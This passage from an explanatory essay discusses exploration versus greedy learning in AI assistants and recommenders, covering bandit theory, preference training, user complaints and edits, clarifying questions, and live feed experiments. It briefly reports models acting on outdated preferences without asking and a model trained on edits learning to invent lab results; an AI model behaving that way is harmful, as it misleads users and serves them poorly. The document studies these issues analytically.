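Here X is the list of a person's characteristics, and the 1(…) term keeps only the people on one side of a dividing line. The eigenvalue is positive if those people's characteristics vary in every direction. Wherever the line between the two options falls under the system's current estimates, the people on each side must vary enough to reveal errors in those estimates.

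This condition excludes constants that are the same for every user. Suppose short answers are worth x + c, where c is such a constant. If the assistant estimates c at −3, it rates short answers below long ones for everyone and never gives a short one, however varied the users are. Including c would require adding a characteristic that equals 1 for everyone, and a dividing line could then put all users on the same side. The theorem therefore does not apply when a system underrates an option for every user, as the assistant that always writes a page does.

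Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm*, point out that the condition also implies that even the best policy would choose each option for a substantial share of people, so it fails for options that are seldom best. Their own result needs only small random variation in the characteristics of each option, but it depends on how the options are related. If one set of weights determines the value of every option, as in the earlier case of worked examples, tables and length, each choice teaches the system about all of them, and a greedy system can start with no data. If each option has its own weights, the system needs some initial data on every option. Kannan and colleagues show that without enough of it, the system has a fixed chance of getting stuck in some simple cases, so its loss grows in proportion to the number of people it serves.

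The random variation must also affect every feature. An assistant that always writes exactly a page never sees how the user responds to a shorter answer, but if its answers vary a little in length, a shorter one will sometimes look best, and the assistant can learn from the user's response.

Under similar conditions, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) proves that a greedy system does nearly as well on average as any other method. As practical evidence, Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and others in which a greedy method did better than a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. In many applications, deliberate exploration apparently loses more than it gains.

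*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) is less favorable to greedy methods, finding that they succeed only in problems with a property called self-identifiability. This roughly means that learning the true average result of an inferior option is enough to show that it is inferior. If an assistant knew that users would accept some kind of answer at least 80 percent of the time, and they accepted long answers only 60 percent of the time, it would know to try something else. Without that knowledge, 60 percent might be the best it could do, as far as it could tell. When the property holds, almost any reasonable method succeeds, so a greedy method's success mostly reflects the problem.

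Developers often don't know in advance whether a system's users are varied enough. Bastani and colleagues propose Greedy-First, a method that begins without experiments and tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If some option has not reached a varied enough group of people, the method starts to experiment. The developers can instead drop that option, knowing that they have little evidence for doing so.

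### Models that train on their own answers

Language models have a source of variety of their own, because they usually choose their words partly at random. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, analyze a common form of preference training that rewards a model for answers people prefer but penalizes it for departing too far from the original model. They call the training greedy because it uses the estimated rewards as they are, with no bonus for uncertain answers. If the estimated reward r of each answer lies between 0 and 1, the probability of an answer after training is proportional to

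(its probability in the original model) × exp(ηr)

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. The formula can raise or lower an answer's probability by at most a factor of exp(η). With η = 3, this is about 20, so a kind of answer that the original model gives 1 percent of the time will still appear at least 0.05 percent of the time. In Wu and colleagues' procedure, one of the two answers in each comparison also comes from the original model. They prove that the total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, much as in the easiest pricing problem, although their bound also contains a factor of exp(η).

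Kang (2026) proves a stronger result about how quickly such training identifies the best answer in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. The total loss from choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. The result requires that the reward model can represent the true reward, and that the best answer to each prompt beats all the others by some minimum amount. The model must also keep sampling at random while it collects data, so the proof does not cover a product that learns only from reactions to its top-rated answer.

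Both results compare the trained model only with answers that the original model could already give. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and failing to find it does not count as a loss. Language models give almost any text some probability, but many answers are too rare to appear in any realistic amount of data.

Training on a model's own answers can make rare answers more common. In each round, people compare answers from the current model, and training makes the preferred kinds more likely, so the next round contains more of them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that this improves coverage if each round has enough comparisons. The number needed depends on how poorly the original model covers the best answers. To reduce the error to 0.1, a method that learns only from the original model's answers needs about 100 times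 that number in the worst case, while training on fresh answers each round needs only a few times that number, ignoring constants.

Below the threshold, that guarantee does not hold. If two-line replies are as rare as the one-in-10,000 replies mentioned earlier, a round of 1,000 answers has a 90 percent chance of containing none. Training then adjusts the probabilities of other answers without any evidence about short ones. The same paper proposes drawing half of the training answers from the current model and half from a fixed mixture, designed in advance to cover the full range of features. Learning then no longer depends on the original model's coverage, and two rounds are enough. This amounts to a mixing rate of one half, but the unusual answers go to whoever labels the training data and need not reach the product's users.

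Experiments also suggest that a model's own answers are not always the best training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models either on answers from a fixed public dataset or on the models' own answers. An automated judge decided which answers were better. The table shows how often, adjusted for length, each model beat a reference model on a standard test.

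| Model | Before training | After training on fixed data | After training on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8B) | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr (7B) | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three at the start, gained three times as much from its own answers as from the fixed data. Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse. But after Zephyr had trained for one round on the fixed data, a second round on its own answers raised its score from 20.8 to 33.3 percent, compared with 23.8 percent for a second round on fixed data. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need varied answers first and high-quality ones later. They measured test scores rather than coverage, but the results fit the idea that a model learns well from its own answers only once it gives good ones often enough.

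## Learning about options without offering them

The third premise, that there is no other evidence about withheld options, is much less plausible for an assistant that people talk to than for an auction. A seller learns very little from a buyer who stays away, but an assistant's users make requests, such as "shorter, please" after a page-long answer. They also complain, rewrite drafts and answer questions, and a developer can consult paid raters or other users' records.

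### Requests and complaints

A user's request can point directly to an option the system did not offer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and replies that they wanted only yes or no. The reply shows that a one-word answer, which the model had not offered, would have been better. The paper's training method uses such replies without asking for ratings. It compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its answer before and after it is given the user's reply, and reinforces the words that the reply makes more likely.

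What people ask for also tends to match what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by the 1,396 paid participants who had prompted them. Participants who asked in writing for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings, even if they had asked in an earlier conversation.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests how much complaints and corrections help by having models rewrite faulty answers with and without this feedback. In 2,000 cases with planted errors, feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86 to 96 percent for a large model and from 43 to 78 percent for a small one. In 1,000 cases from real conversations, it raised the rate from 70 to 89 percent for the large model and from 26 to 53 percent for the small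 one. These last figures are less reliable because they come from an AI judge that agreed only weakly with a human check.

Some complaints apply only to the person who makes them. If a user complains that a pasta recipe isn't vegan, that is no reason to give everyone a vegan recipe. A model classified 47.9 percent of the real feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Developers can also overlook how useful feedback is. In the real cases where only the rewrite with feedback fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that rewrite 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one.

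The larger problem is that people leave many wishes unspoken. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people finished AI-generated pages, such as an event planner, and asked what they would change. They suggested 332 changes, but often said that a polished page had not seemed like something they could change. In a second study, 12 people used a system that placed questions and alternatives in the pages it generated. Of the 169 preferences they rated, 63 percent had occurred to them only when they saw one of these prompts. They could also type any request, yet the researchers identified 11 preferences that people had but never expressed, in one case because the person felt "too lazy."

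Others want something different but cannot say what. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), nine of 12 people felt this way about their social media feeds. Four had tried the search bar and given up. A user's silence after a page-long answer is therefore only weak evidence that they would not have preferred a short one.

### What a count of complaints can show

*Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) analyzes a similar problem mathematically. Coding agents read a file of instructions at the start of each session, such as "run pytest after every edit." A curator reads transcripts of past sessions and decides which instructions to add or delete. For an instruction in the file, the transcripts show whether it was relevant, whether the agent followed it and sometimes whether following it did harm. A missing instruction shows up only when its absence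 causes a problem that a reviewer notices. Liu and colleagues call this a gap sighting.

If a missing instruction is relevant in a share p of sessions, and the reviewer notices the gap in a share δ of those, sightings occur at the rate δp. A rate of 5 percent could mean that the instruction is relevant in half of all sessions and the reviewer notices a tenth of the gaps, or that it is relevant in a tenth of sessions and the reviewer notices half of them. The curator can distinguish these cases by including an instruction in some sessions and omitting it from others, provided the reviewer notices every kind of gap equally often. Some sightings are false alarms. Under certain conditions, the curator does best to add an instruction after two sightings within a set period.

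Sightings do not show how much a missing instruction would help. Adding it to the file reveals this only if the curator also measures the gains. Suppose the agent would follow an instruction in 40 percent of sessions, and the extra text to process subtracts 0.1 from the value of every session. If following the instruction gains 0.5, including it is worth 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.1 per session. If following it gains only 0.1, including it loses 0.06 per session. The transcripts look the same in both cases. Liu and colleagues prove that any rule for editing the file must then fall short of the better choice by at least 0.03 per session on average in one of the two cases, however many sessions there are.

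How often the agent follows an instruction doesn't show how valuable the instruction is, either. In one example, the agent follows a helpful instruction 10 percent of the time and a slightly harmful one 80 percent of the time. A curator who deletes the instruction the agent follows less often will almost certainly delete the helpful one.

This model is about instructions rather than tastes, and a user's complaint can include more information than a gap sighting, such as how badly an answer missed. But the model describes well what a company learns by counting complaints. If 2 percent of users ask for shorter replies, the company can't tell from that number whether few people want them or few bother to ask, or whether a short reply would save a user a second or an hour. Users also have little reason to complain about a page-long answer that is good enough, even if two lines would have been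 better, just as a missing instruction leaves no trace in a session that goes well.

### Edits

Unlike many complaints, an edit includes the text the user wanted. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes training the model to produce the edited version, or treating that version as the winner in a comparison with the original. Either way, the data include an answer that the system did not offer.

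Edits are probably better evidence of what people want removed than of what they want added, because cutting a page down to two lines takes seconds, while expanding two lines into a page means writing the rest. Users will also leave a flaw alone if fixing it isn't worth the effort to them.

Another difficulty is that people's edits can include information the system did not have. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 medical encounters in which an AI product had drafted notes for clinicians to edit. They estimate that more than 45 percent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. If a clinician adds a recent lab result, for example, a model that learns to imitate such notes may learn to make up lab results.

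Real edits of this kind are not public, so the researchers tested the risk on simulated ones. Three models drafted summaries of hospital stays from public records, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written. Training on the edited drafts made the models' summaries more like the clinicians'. Qwen-2.5-7B's score for agreement on medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, but its accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. When the researchers first removed the unsupported edits, the summaries still improved, with little or no loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners then compared summaries for ten patients. In eight cases, they found the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on raw edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine cases.

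The filter was a language model that agreed with clinicians on roughly 78 percent of the edits they checked, so it would let some unsupported edits through. It could also discard useful evidence. Clinicians who keep adding lab results want them in the notes, and the best response may be to give the product access to those results.

### Direct questions

An assistant can also ask people what they want. A seller who asked absent buyers what they would pay could not trust the answers, because buyers could get a lower reserve price by giving a low figure. An assistant's user usually gains by answering truthfully, but may not know what they want.

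In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. For each feature, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could state a preference on all ten right away. When participants asked for examples, they then stated a preference 85 percent of the time. When they asked for an explanation, they did so 75 percent of the time. Some of these preferences may have been weak. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports that people sometimes answer questions they have no strong feelings about, and recommends letting them mark their answers as tentative.

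People can also be wrong about what matters to them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted help, but it had almost no relation to their choices, which were best predicted by the effort a task required. Participants in Chen and colleagues' data said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity, but these priorities revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length and formatting, were related to their ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it had. A request for shorter answers may be more informative than such priorities because it names a concrete feature.

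Written instructions still contain a good deal of information. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then make 13 more choices. An AI that saw the earlier choices predicted 74 percent of the later ones, and one that saw the instructions predicted 71 percent. Two past choices were as useful as the instructions. Participants mostly seemed to have trouble putting their preferences into words, since instructions an AI wrote in their place did about as well as the choices. The later lotteries closely resembled the earlier ones, which favors past choices. For an option unlike anything in the records, a sentence from the user could easily be more useful than past choices.

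A system can also describe what it has inferred from people's choices and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this on choices about moral dilemmas and films. Corrections improved predictions about the dilemmas by 4.5 percentage points when people could only confirm or remove a statement, and by 2.3 points when they could adjust it on a scale. For films, adjusting statements on a scale improved predictions by 2.6 points, but confirming or removing them made no improvement. Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices, which suggests that they could be useful when an assistant has few records of a user's choices. But participants preferred the corrected film profiles even when these predicted no better than the originals, so a user's approval does not show that a profile is accurate.

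Questions take up users' attention, and pointless ones are more annoying than useful ones. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the less worthwhile questions more tiring 75 percent of the time. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) proposes weighing the benefit of an answer against the burden of asking. On a household planning task, this method satisfied users' preferences 13 to 15 percent better than a model trained to ask for clarification, while asking a fifth as many questions.

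However, such a rule can preserve a mistake. Suppose a user who wants a short reply loses a minute whenever they get a page, and answering a question takes ten seconds. If the assistant estimates a 30 percent chance that the user wants a short reply, asking saves 18 seconds on average and is worthwhile. If it wrongly estimates 5 percent, asking appears to save only 3 seconds, so it never asks and never discovers its mistake. The assistant can avoid this by counting the benefit to later replies. If the answer holds for the next 20, the expected saving is a minute.

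Asking can also make users less likely to complain. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), clarifying questions can make them feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer, even if it still has problems.

### Assistants that act instead of asking

Current models often don't ask about a user's preferences when they could. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies what an assistant should do when a remembered preference may be out of date. In their example, a user who has said they prefer savory food later mentions exploring local bakeries. The assistant could recommend something savory anyway, ask an open question, check whether the preference still holds, suggest several options or drop the old preference.

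Three annotators read each of 500 dialogues, in five languages, and picked the response they liked best. When the preference in the dialogue was well established, they picked a response that acted on it 90.4 percent of the time. When it was uncertain, they did so only 8.5 percent of the time, and most of their choices were split almost evenly among asking, checking and suggesting several options.

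Eight models then took part in simulated conversations of the same kind. In the table, a response is suitable if it uses a strategy annotators favored in that situation.

| Remembered preference | Annotators chose acting on it | Models mainly acted on it | Models picked a suitable response from four | Models wrote a suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.4% | 83% | 90.3% | 83.1% |
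| Uncertain | 8.5% | 59% | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 6.2% | 52% | 83.5% | 47.9% |

Two of the four responses offered were always suitable, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. In uncertain cases, the models recognized a suitable response far more often than that but wrote one little more than a third of the time. They failed because they did not select a suitable strategy on their own. When the researchers told them which one to use, they used it 95 percent of the time.

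Better prompts did not solve the problem. Explaining the strategies, giving examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly made the models more cautious, even when the preference was settled. Dey and colleagues then applied a simple classifier to the internal activity of four smaller models. In 80.5 percent of cases, it correctly identified whether a preference was established, uncertain or revised, but this information had little detectable connection to the strategy the model used.

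They therefore trained these models with an extra reward for making that connection, based on how closely the strategy a model was internally preparing to use matched the mix of strategies annotators preferred in that situation. Standard reinforcement learning had raised the share of suitable responses from 48.0 to 55.5 percent, and the extra reward raised it to 65.5 percent. The share of responses that a simulated user accepted rose from 43.5 to 48.0 percent. Acceptance was still lower among unfamiliar users than familiar ones, but the gap shrank from 7.5 to 5.0 percentage points.

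This habit limits what an assistant can learn from a user's choices. If it keeps recommending savory food, it sees reactions only to savory food, even though the user has hinted at something else and would probably have welcomed a question.

### Raters and other users

The annotators in that study judged other people's conversations, as paid raters often do. Raters can see answers that a product never gives, as Meta's do, but a rater paid to compare answers carefully may not want what a user in a hurry wants. Outsiders' judgments can also be crude. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) found that annotators tended to merge many separate qualities of a dialogue into one overall impression.

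Raters do not always agree with themselves, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. The rate was 74 percent when they had found one answer much better and 59 percent when they had found it only slightly better, so small improvements are hard to detect this way. Expert raters are also slow. In one of Jeong and colleagues' checks, nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgments, an average of 18 minutes each.

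Using other users' records places no burden on the current user, but those records provide direct evidence about a withheld option only if someone else has already received it. In Chen and colleagues' data, a better model of what participants liked in general improved predictions of their choices by 1.11 percentage points, while information about the individual added at most 0.13. Individuals did differ consistently, especially in how they valued length, but half had six or fewer conversations, too few to estimate these differences well. Other users' choices can therefore show that most people like short replies without showing whether a particular user does.

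### Options that nobody thinks to mention

The third premise is false as a general claim about assistants, because a single request for a shorter answer refutes it. A narrower version holds for options that users have never seen and whose absence causes no obvious problems, unless the system can extrapolate from similar options. A user who is content with page-long replies and has never seen a two-line one is unlikely to request it, and an assistant that is confident the user doesn't want shorter replies has little reason to ask whether they do.

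The examples in Saracay and colleagues' study and the alternatives in Kim and colleagues' study worked best for unfamiliar options. Both show people something they had not thought of, which is already a form of exploration, though seeing an example takes less of a user's time than receiving an unwanted answer. A developer can also show the option to raters first, which spares users but leaves open whether users would agree with the raters.

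## What exploration costs the people being helped

The fourth premise is that a little exploration fills the gap cheaply. A seller who explores gives up revenue, but when an assistant explores, the cost falls on its users. The helpfulness loss is the benefit a user forgoes when the system offers something other than the option it thinks best. With a mixing rate of ε, the average loss per occasion is

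ε × (value of the best guess − value of the option tried)

Suppose a page-long answer saves a user five minutes and a two-line reply saves three. If the assistant gives the two-line reply once in every 100 answers, the user loses two minutes that time, or an average of 1.2 seconds per answer. If the two-line reply turns out to be better, the user gains from the experiment. The assistant can't know the difference between the two replies beforehand, because the experiment is meant to measure it.

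### Why rare trials teach less than rare auctions

In the auctions that Chawla and colleagues study, buyers bid before they know which auction the seller will run, so the error grows only with log(1/ε).

An assistant's user sees the offer before reacting to it, so their reaction to a page-long answer is the same whether they had a one in ten or a one in a thousand chance of getting two lines instead. The assistant gets direct evidence about short replies on only εN of N occasions, so its error is proportional to 1/√(εN), as in an ideal A/B test. At ε = 0.001, the assistant's factor of 1/√ε is about 32, while the seller's factor of log(1/ε) is about 7. The data needed to offset each factor grows with its square, so, other terms aside, the assistant needs 1,000 times as much data to make up for such a low mixing rate, and the seller only about 48 times as much.

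A low mixing rate reduces the seller's total cost of reaching a given accuracy. For the assistant, however, total loss and accuracy both depend on the number of trials, εN, so 100 trials cause the same total loss at any mixing rate. Those trials take 1,000 occasions at ε = 0.1 and 100,000 at ε = 0.001. A lower rate makes each user's share of the loss smaller but delays the answer.

The auction theorems also require at least two competing bidders, but a user who receives an offer competes with no one. The guarantee that mixing costs the seller at most a share ε of the revenue does not apply here either, because a bad answer, unlike an auction, can be worse than none.

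Chawla and colleagues prove that it is much easier to tell which of two auctions earns more than to measure their revenues. For a fixed difference in revenue, the probability of choosing the wrong auction shrinks exponentially as the number of bids grows. The same is true of trials with users, and an assistant usually only needs to identify the better option.

### When a test pays for itself

In Jackson and colleagues' illustration of Cursor's training, the reward for showing a suggestion is the probability of acceptance minus 0.25, and the reward for showing nothing is 0. If the system estimates that programmers would accept a certain class of suggestions 20 percent of the time, the expected reward for showing one is −0.05, so the system hides them all. But the true rate might be 40 percent, in which case showing one would earn 0.15 on average.

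The system can test these suggestions by showing them 100 times and continuing only if programmers accept at least 30. This rule gives the wrong decision less than 2 percent of the time, whichever acceptance rate is true. If the doubt about the suggestions is right, the test loses 5 units of reward. If it is wrong, each later showing gains 0.15 units, so 34 showings gain more than the 5 units the test put at risk.

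Whether to run the test depends on how likely the higher rate is. If the probability is 5 percent, the trials lose 5 units with probability 0.95 and gain 15 with probability 0.05, an expected loss of 4 units. Each later occasion has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075 units. The expected benefit therefore makes up for the loss after about 530 later occasions, ignoring the small chance of a wrong decision.

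| Probability that the true rate is 40% | Expected cost of 100 trials | Later occasions needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 33 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 530 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 3,200 |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 33,200 |

The system can reduce the burden on the people it helps by ending the test as soon as the results favor one rate by 99 to 1, which takes only about 50 trials on average.

Even the number in the last row is small for a product that handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, so the fourth premise looks safe for facts that hold across many users, but much weaker for personal tastes. After sitting through 100 trials, a programmer who sees this kind of suggestion ten times a day would need 53 days to reach 530 occasions, and by then their work may have changed. The result also depends heavily on the probability in the first column. A system that is overconfident about the acceptance rate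 will probably also underestimate the value of testing it.

High stakes can reverse the answer. Suppose one showing in 1,000 leads to a serious bug that reduces the programmer's reward by 100 units, which lowers the expected reward of every showing by another 0.1. The 100 trials now lose 15 units if the lower acceptance rate is true, and each later showing gains only 0.05 if the higher rate is true. If the higher rate has a 5 percent probability, it takes 5,600 later occasions to make up for the test's expected loss. If the bug reduces the reward by 200 units, the suggestions aren't worth showing even if programmers accept 40 percent of them. The test is unlikely to reveal this, because there is a 90 percent chance that 100 trials will contain no serious bug. The acceptance rate would then look excellent, and the system would start showing the suggestions to everyone.

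### The cost of a glance

At the other extreme, an unwanted suggestion may take almost no time to ignore. In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) studied systems that suggest how to finish a word. They first assumed that reading and ignoring a five-letter suggestion takes about half as long as writing a character, and that longer suggestions take longer. But in an experiment with nine people at a keyboard, they found that the delay did not depend on length. It was 10 milliseconds for a suggestion that matched what the person wanted to type and 50 milliseconds for one that did not, so 100 unwanted suggestions would add five seconds.

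The study also found no evidence that showing more suggestions made people less likely to accept later ones, though nine people could easily be too few to reveal such an effect. Completing a word is an unusually easy case, because people can dismiss a wrong suggestion without thinking. Checking a block of code or a paragraph of advice takes much longer.

Time is also an imperfect measure of helpfulness. Chitnis and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Quinn and Zhai that people often prefer having suggestions even when these slow their typing, because they find typing with them less tiring. The helpfulness loss can therefore be larger or smaller, or even become a gain, depending on whether a developer measures time or asks people which version they prefer.

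### What live experiments have measured

The best measurements of exploration's costs come from video feeds. In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) measured the costs separately from the benefits on Facebook Watch. They showed some users feeds in which about 6 percent of the videos were exploratory, meaning they came from creators the user had not engaged with before. They also trained two versions of the recommendation model on equally large datasets, one with data from exploration and one without, so any difference between the versions came from the kind of data. They followed four groups of users for four weeks, one group for each combination of feed and model.

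| Exploratory videos shown | Model trained on exploration data | Engagement compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | – |
| Yes | No | −0.53% |
| No | Yes | +0.28% |
| Yes | Yes | No significant change |

If engagement is spread evenly across videos, a 0.53 percent loss from 6 percent of videos means each exploratory video drew about 9 percent less engagement than the one it replaced. The gap is small because the system filtered out low-quality creators and picked ones similar to those the user already watched.

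The data made up for about half of the loss from exploration within four weeks. Users who got both the exploratory videos and the better model watched about as much as before and were as likely to come back. They also formed 3.5 percent more strong connections, defined as repeated engagement with the same creator. Mahajan and colleagues found that such connections correlate with higher engagement later. This suggests a longer-term benefit but does not prove one, since people who watch a lot will form more connections anyway.

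Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, argue that ordinary A/B tests miss much of the benefit of exploration. If exploration in one group uncovers a good video, the system can recommend it to the other group as well, so the difference between them disappears. They therefore divided the videos as well as the users on a short-video platform with billions of users, so that, for example, 5 percent of users would see only their own 5 percent of the videos. One group's feed reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video had received enough positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for these places and competed with the rest. Three months later, the number of successful videos was about 50 percent higher in that group than in the other, whether success meant 10,000 or 10 million positive reactions.

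Su and colleagues hid a random part of the videos from some users for four weeks to find out whether users benefit from a larger selection. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time. The company predicted satisfaction from surveys. The researchers infer that adding good videos would have the opposite effect. This is plausible, but people may miss videos they lose more than they would value extra ones, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit may level off.

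Their last experiment tested exploration directly. The system ranked videos by a random draw around each one's predicted success, rather than by the prediction itself, with a wider spread where the model was less certain. Over six weeks, the number of satisfied daily users rose, and users reacted positively to 1.25 percent more topics, so exploration did them no net harm in this case. Part of the gain may not come from learning, however, because videos the model is uncertain about tend to be new, and people who use this feed like new videos.

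More recent systems use language models to make better guesses about what to try. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes live tests in which Gemini proposed unfamiliar topics based on a user's past ones, and a second model aligned the proposals with user feedback. The recommendations were newer to users and better than those of existing systems. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model described each user's known interests and suggested new ones, and the system drew one known and one new interest for every request. In a live experiment of more than 30 days, users engaged more and explored more new topics. A language model can predict from its general training that people who watch sourdough videos might enjoy pottery, so the system can explore without choosing blindly, and the gap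 in the helpfulness formula shrinks.

These results are encouraging for the fourth premise, but they come from feeds, where a bad suggestion does little harm. A user can swipe past a dull video in a second, and the next one is probably fine. But someone who asks an assistant a question usually gets one answer and may rely on it.

### Showing two answers at once

Chat products can avoid part of this problem by showing the best guess next to an alternative. In its *feedback policies*, Google tells users of AI Studio, its tool for developers, that they may occasionally see two responses and be asked which they prefer. The user still gets the best guess and loses only the time spent reading the other answer. If that takes 30 seconds and happens once in 100 answers, the average loss is 0.3 seconds per answer, a quarter of the loss from replacing the page in the earlier example. A two-line alternative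 would take less time to read.

People took longer to decide when they had more options to judge, according to *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026). But comparing options may have little effect on how people perform afterward. In a study in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), two thirds of participants compared two plans for solving a problem before carrying one out. They were about as accurate and as fast as participants who had made no comparison, and seeing a second plan had no clear benefit.

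Offering people choices can yield few judgments. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes a tool that shows programmers pairs of code completions from different models inside their editors. The tool served over 4.5 million suggestions and collected about 11,000 judgments, or about one for every 400 suggestions. Some of those a company collects will teach it very little. Lambert shows an example from a chat product in which the two answers are nearly the same, so a user's choice between them is mostly noise.

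### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer can reduce the total burden on people by asking them only about informative pairs of answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested this on a nine-billion-parameter version of the Gemma language model. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model with 100 slightly different scoring networks then predicted the outcome of every possible comparison, and the system asked about the pair on which the networks disagreed most. For a prompt asking whether a remark expressed a positive or negative sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

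With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method did as well as a standard method with 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating both models after every 64 choices, whereas the standard method collected all its choices on answers from the original model before training began. Curves that Asghari and colleagues fitted to their results suggest that a million choices with the new method would do as well as a billion with the standard one, but this 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation far beyond the 200,000 prompts they had for training.

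A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, simulated these choices rather than people making them. It used the Bradley–Terry formula, as did the learning system, so the system's assumption about how choices are made matched the simulation exactly. The simulation also used a single, stable set of preferences and did not include fatigue from difficult comparisons. The gain would probably be smaller with real raters, but even a threefold gain would spare them most of the work.

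The method also shifts some of the work of exploration from people to computers, because nobody has to read the other 14 answers. If the model writes a two-line reply once in 10,000 answers, it will write about 32 of them over 20,000 prompts, compared with 4 if it wrote only two answers to each. People will see those 32 only if the scoring networks disagree about them, so they will never be asked about short replies if all the networks confidently score them as bad.

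Theoretical work shows that exploration can also be badly misdirected. Several methods follow a principle called optimism, treating uncertain answers as if they were good so that the system tries them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers, one worth 1 and the others worth 0. An existing method called VPO favors the two bad answers because of its uncertainty about how they compare with the good one. But it then compares them with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. If rewards can't exceed 1 and the penalty for departing from the original model has a weight β of 0.05, there is at least a 16 percent chance that VPO will lose half a unit or more in every round for about 240 million rounds.

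Always comparing new answers with those of a fixed reference model doesn't solve the problem. If the reference model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins, and the system learns little about which new answers are best. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the latest version of the model with one from the version before. They prove that the total loss over T rounds then grows in proportion to

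T^((β+1)/(β+2))

apart from logarithms and other factors. Developers usually choose a small β, such as 0.02, so this is close to the square root of T. With 100 times as many rounds, the average loss per round falls to about a tenth. The proof covers a fixed list of answers to one prompt, and the bound grows with the square of the length of the list, so it says little about a model that can write any text.

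Another approach is to measure directly what past comparisons have covered. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe each pair by the difference ψ between the features of its two answers and add a bonus of

c √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ

The sum runs over all past comparisons, c sets the strength of the bonus, λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. In the earlier case of worked examples, tables and length, suppose λ is 1 and people have compared pages with and without a worked example 99 times. The bonus for another such comparison has fallen from c to c/10. Nobody has compared a short answer with a long one, so the bonus for that comparison is still c.

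This formula identifies what is missing, but it helps only if the model produces a short answer. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the pairs vary in every direction in every round, which is false for a model that never writes short replies. To save computing time, their practical version also calculates the bonus only for answers already in the data. This version can make rare answers more common, but someone still has to introduce the missing ones, for example by instructing the model to write two lines.

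### Who pays and who benefits

The people who get worse results because of exploration are often not the ones who benefit from it. In the Facebook experiment, one group of users saw exploratory videos but didn't get the better model, which went to another group that saw none. A similar split arises over time in any product. Someone who tries an assistant for a week may take part in its experiments and leave before it has learned anything.

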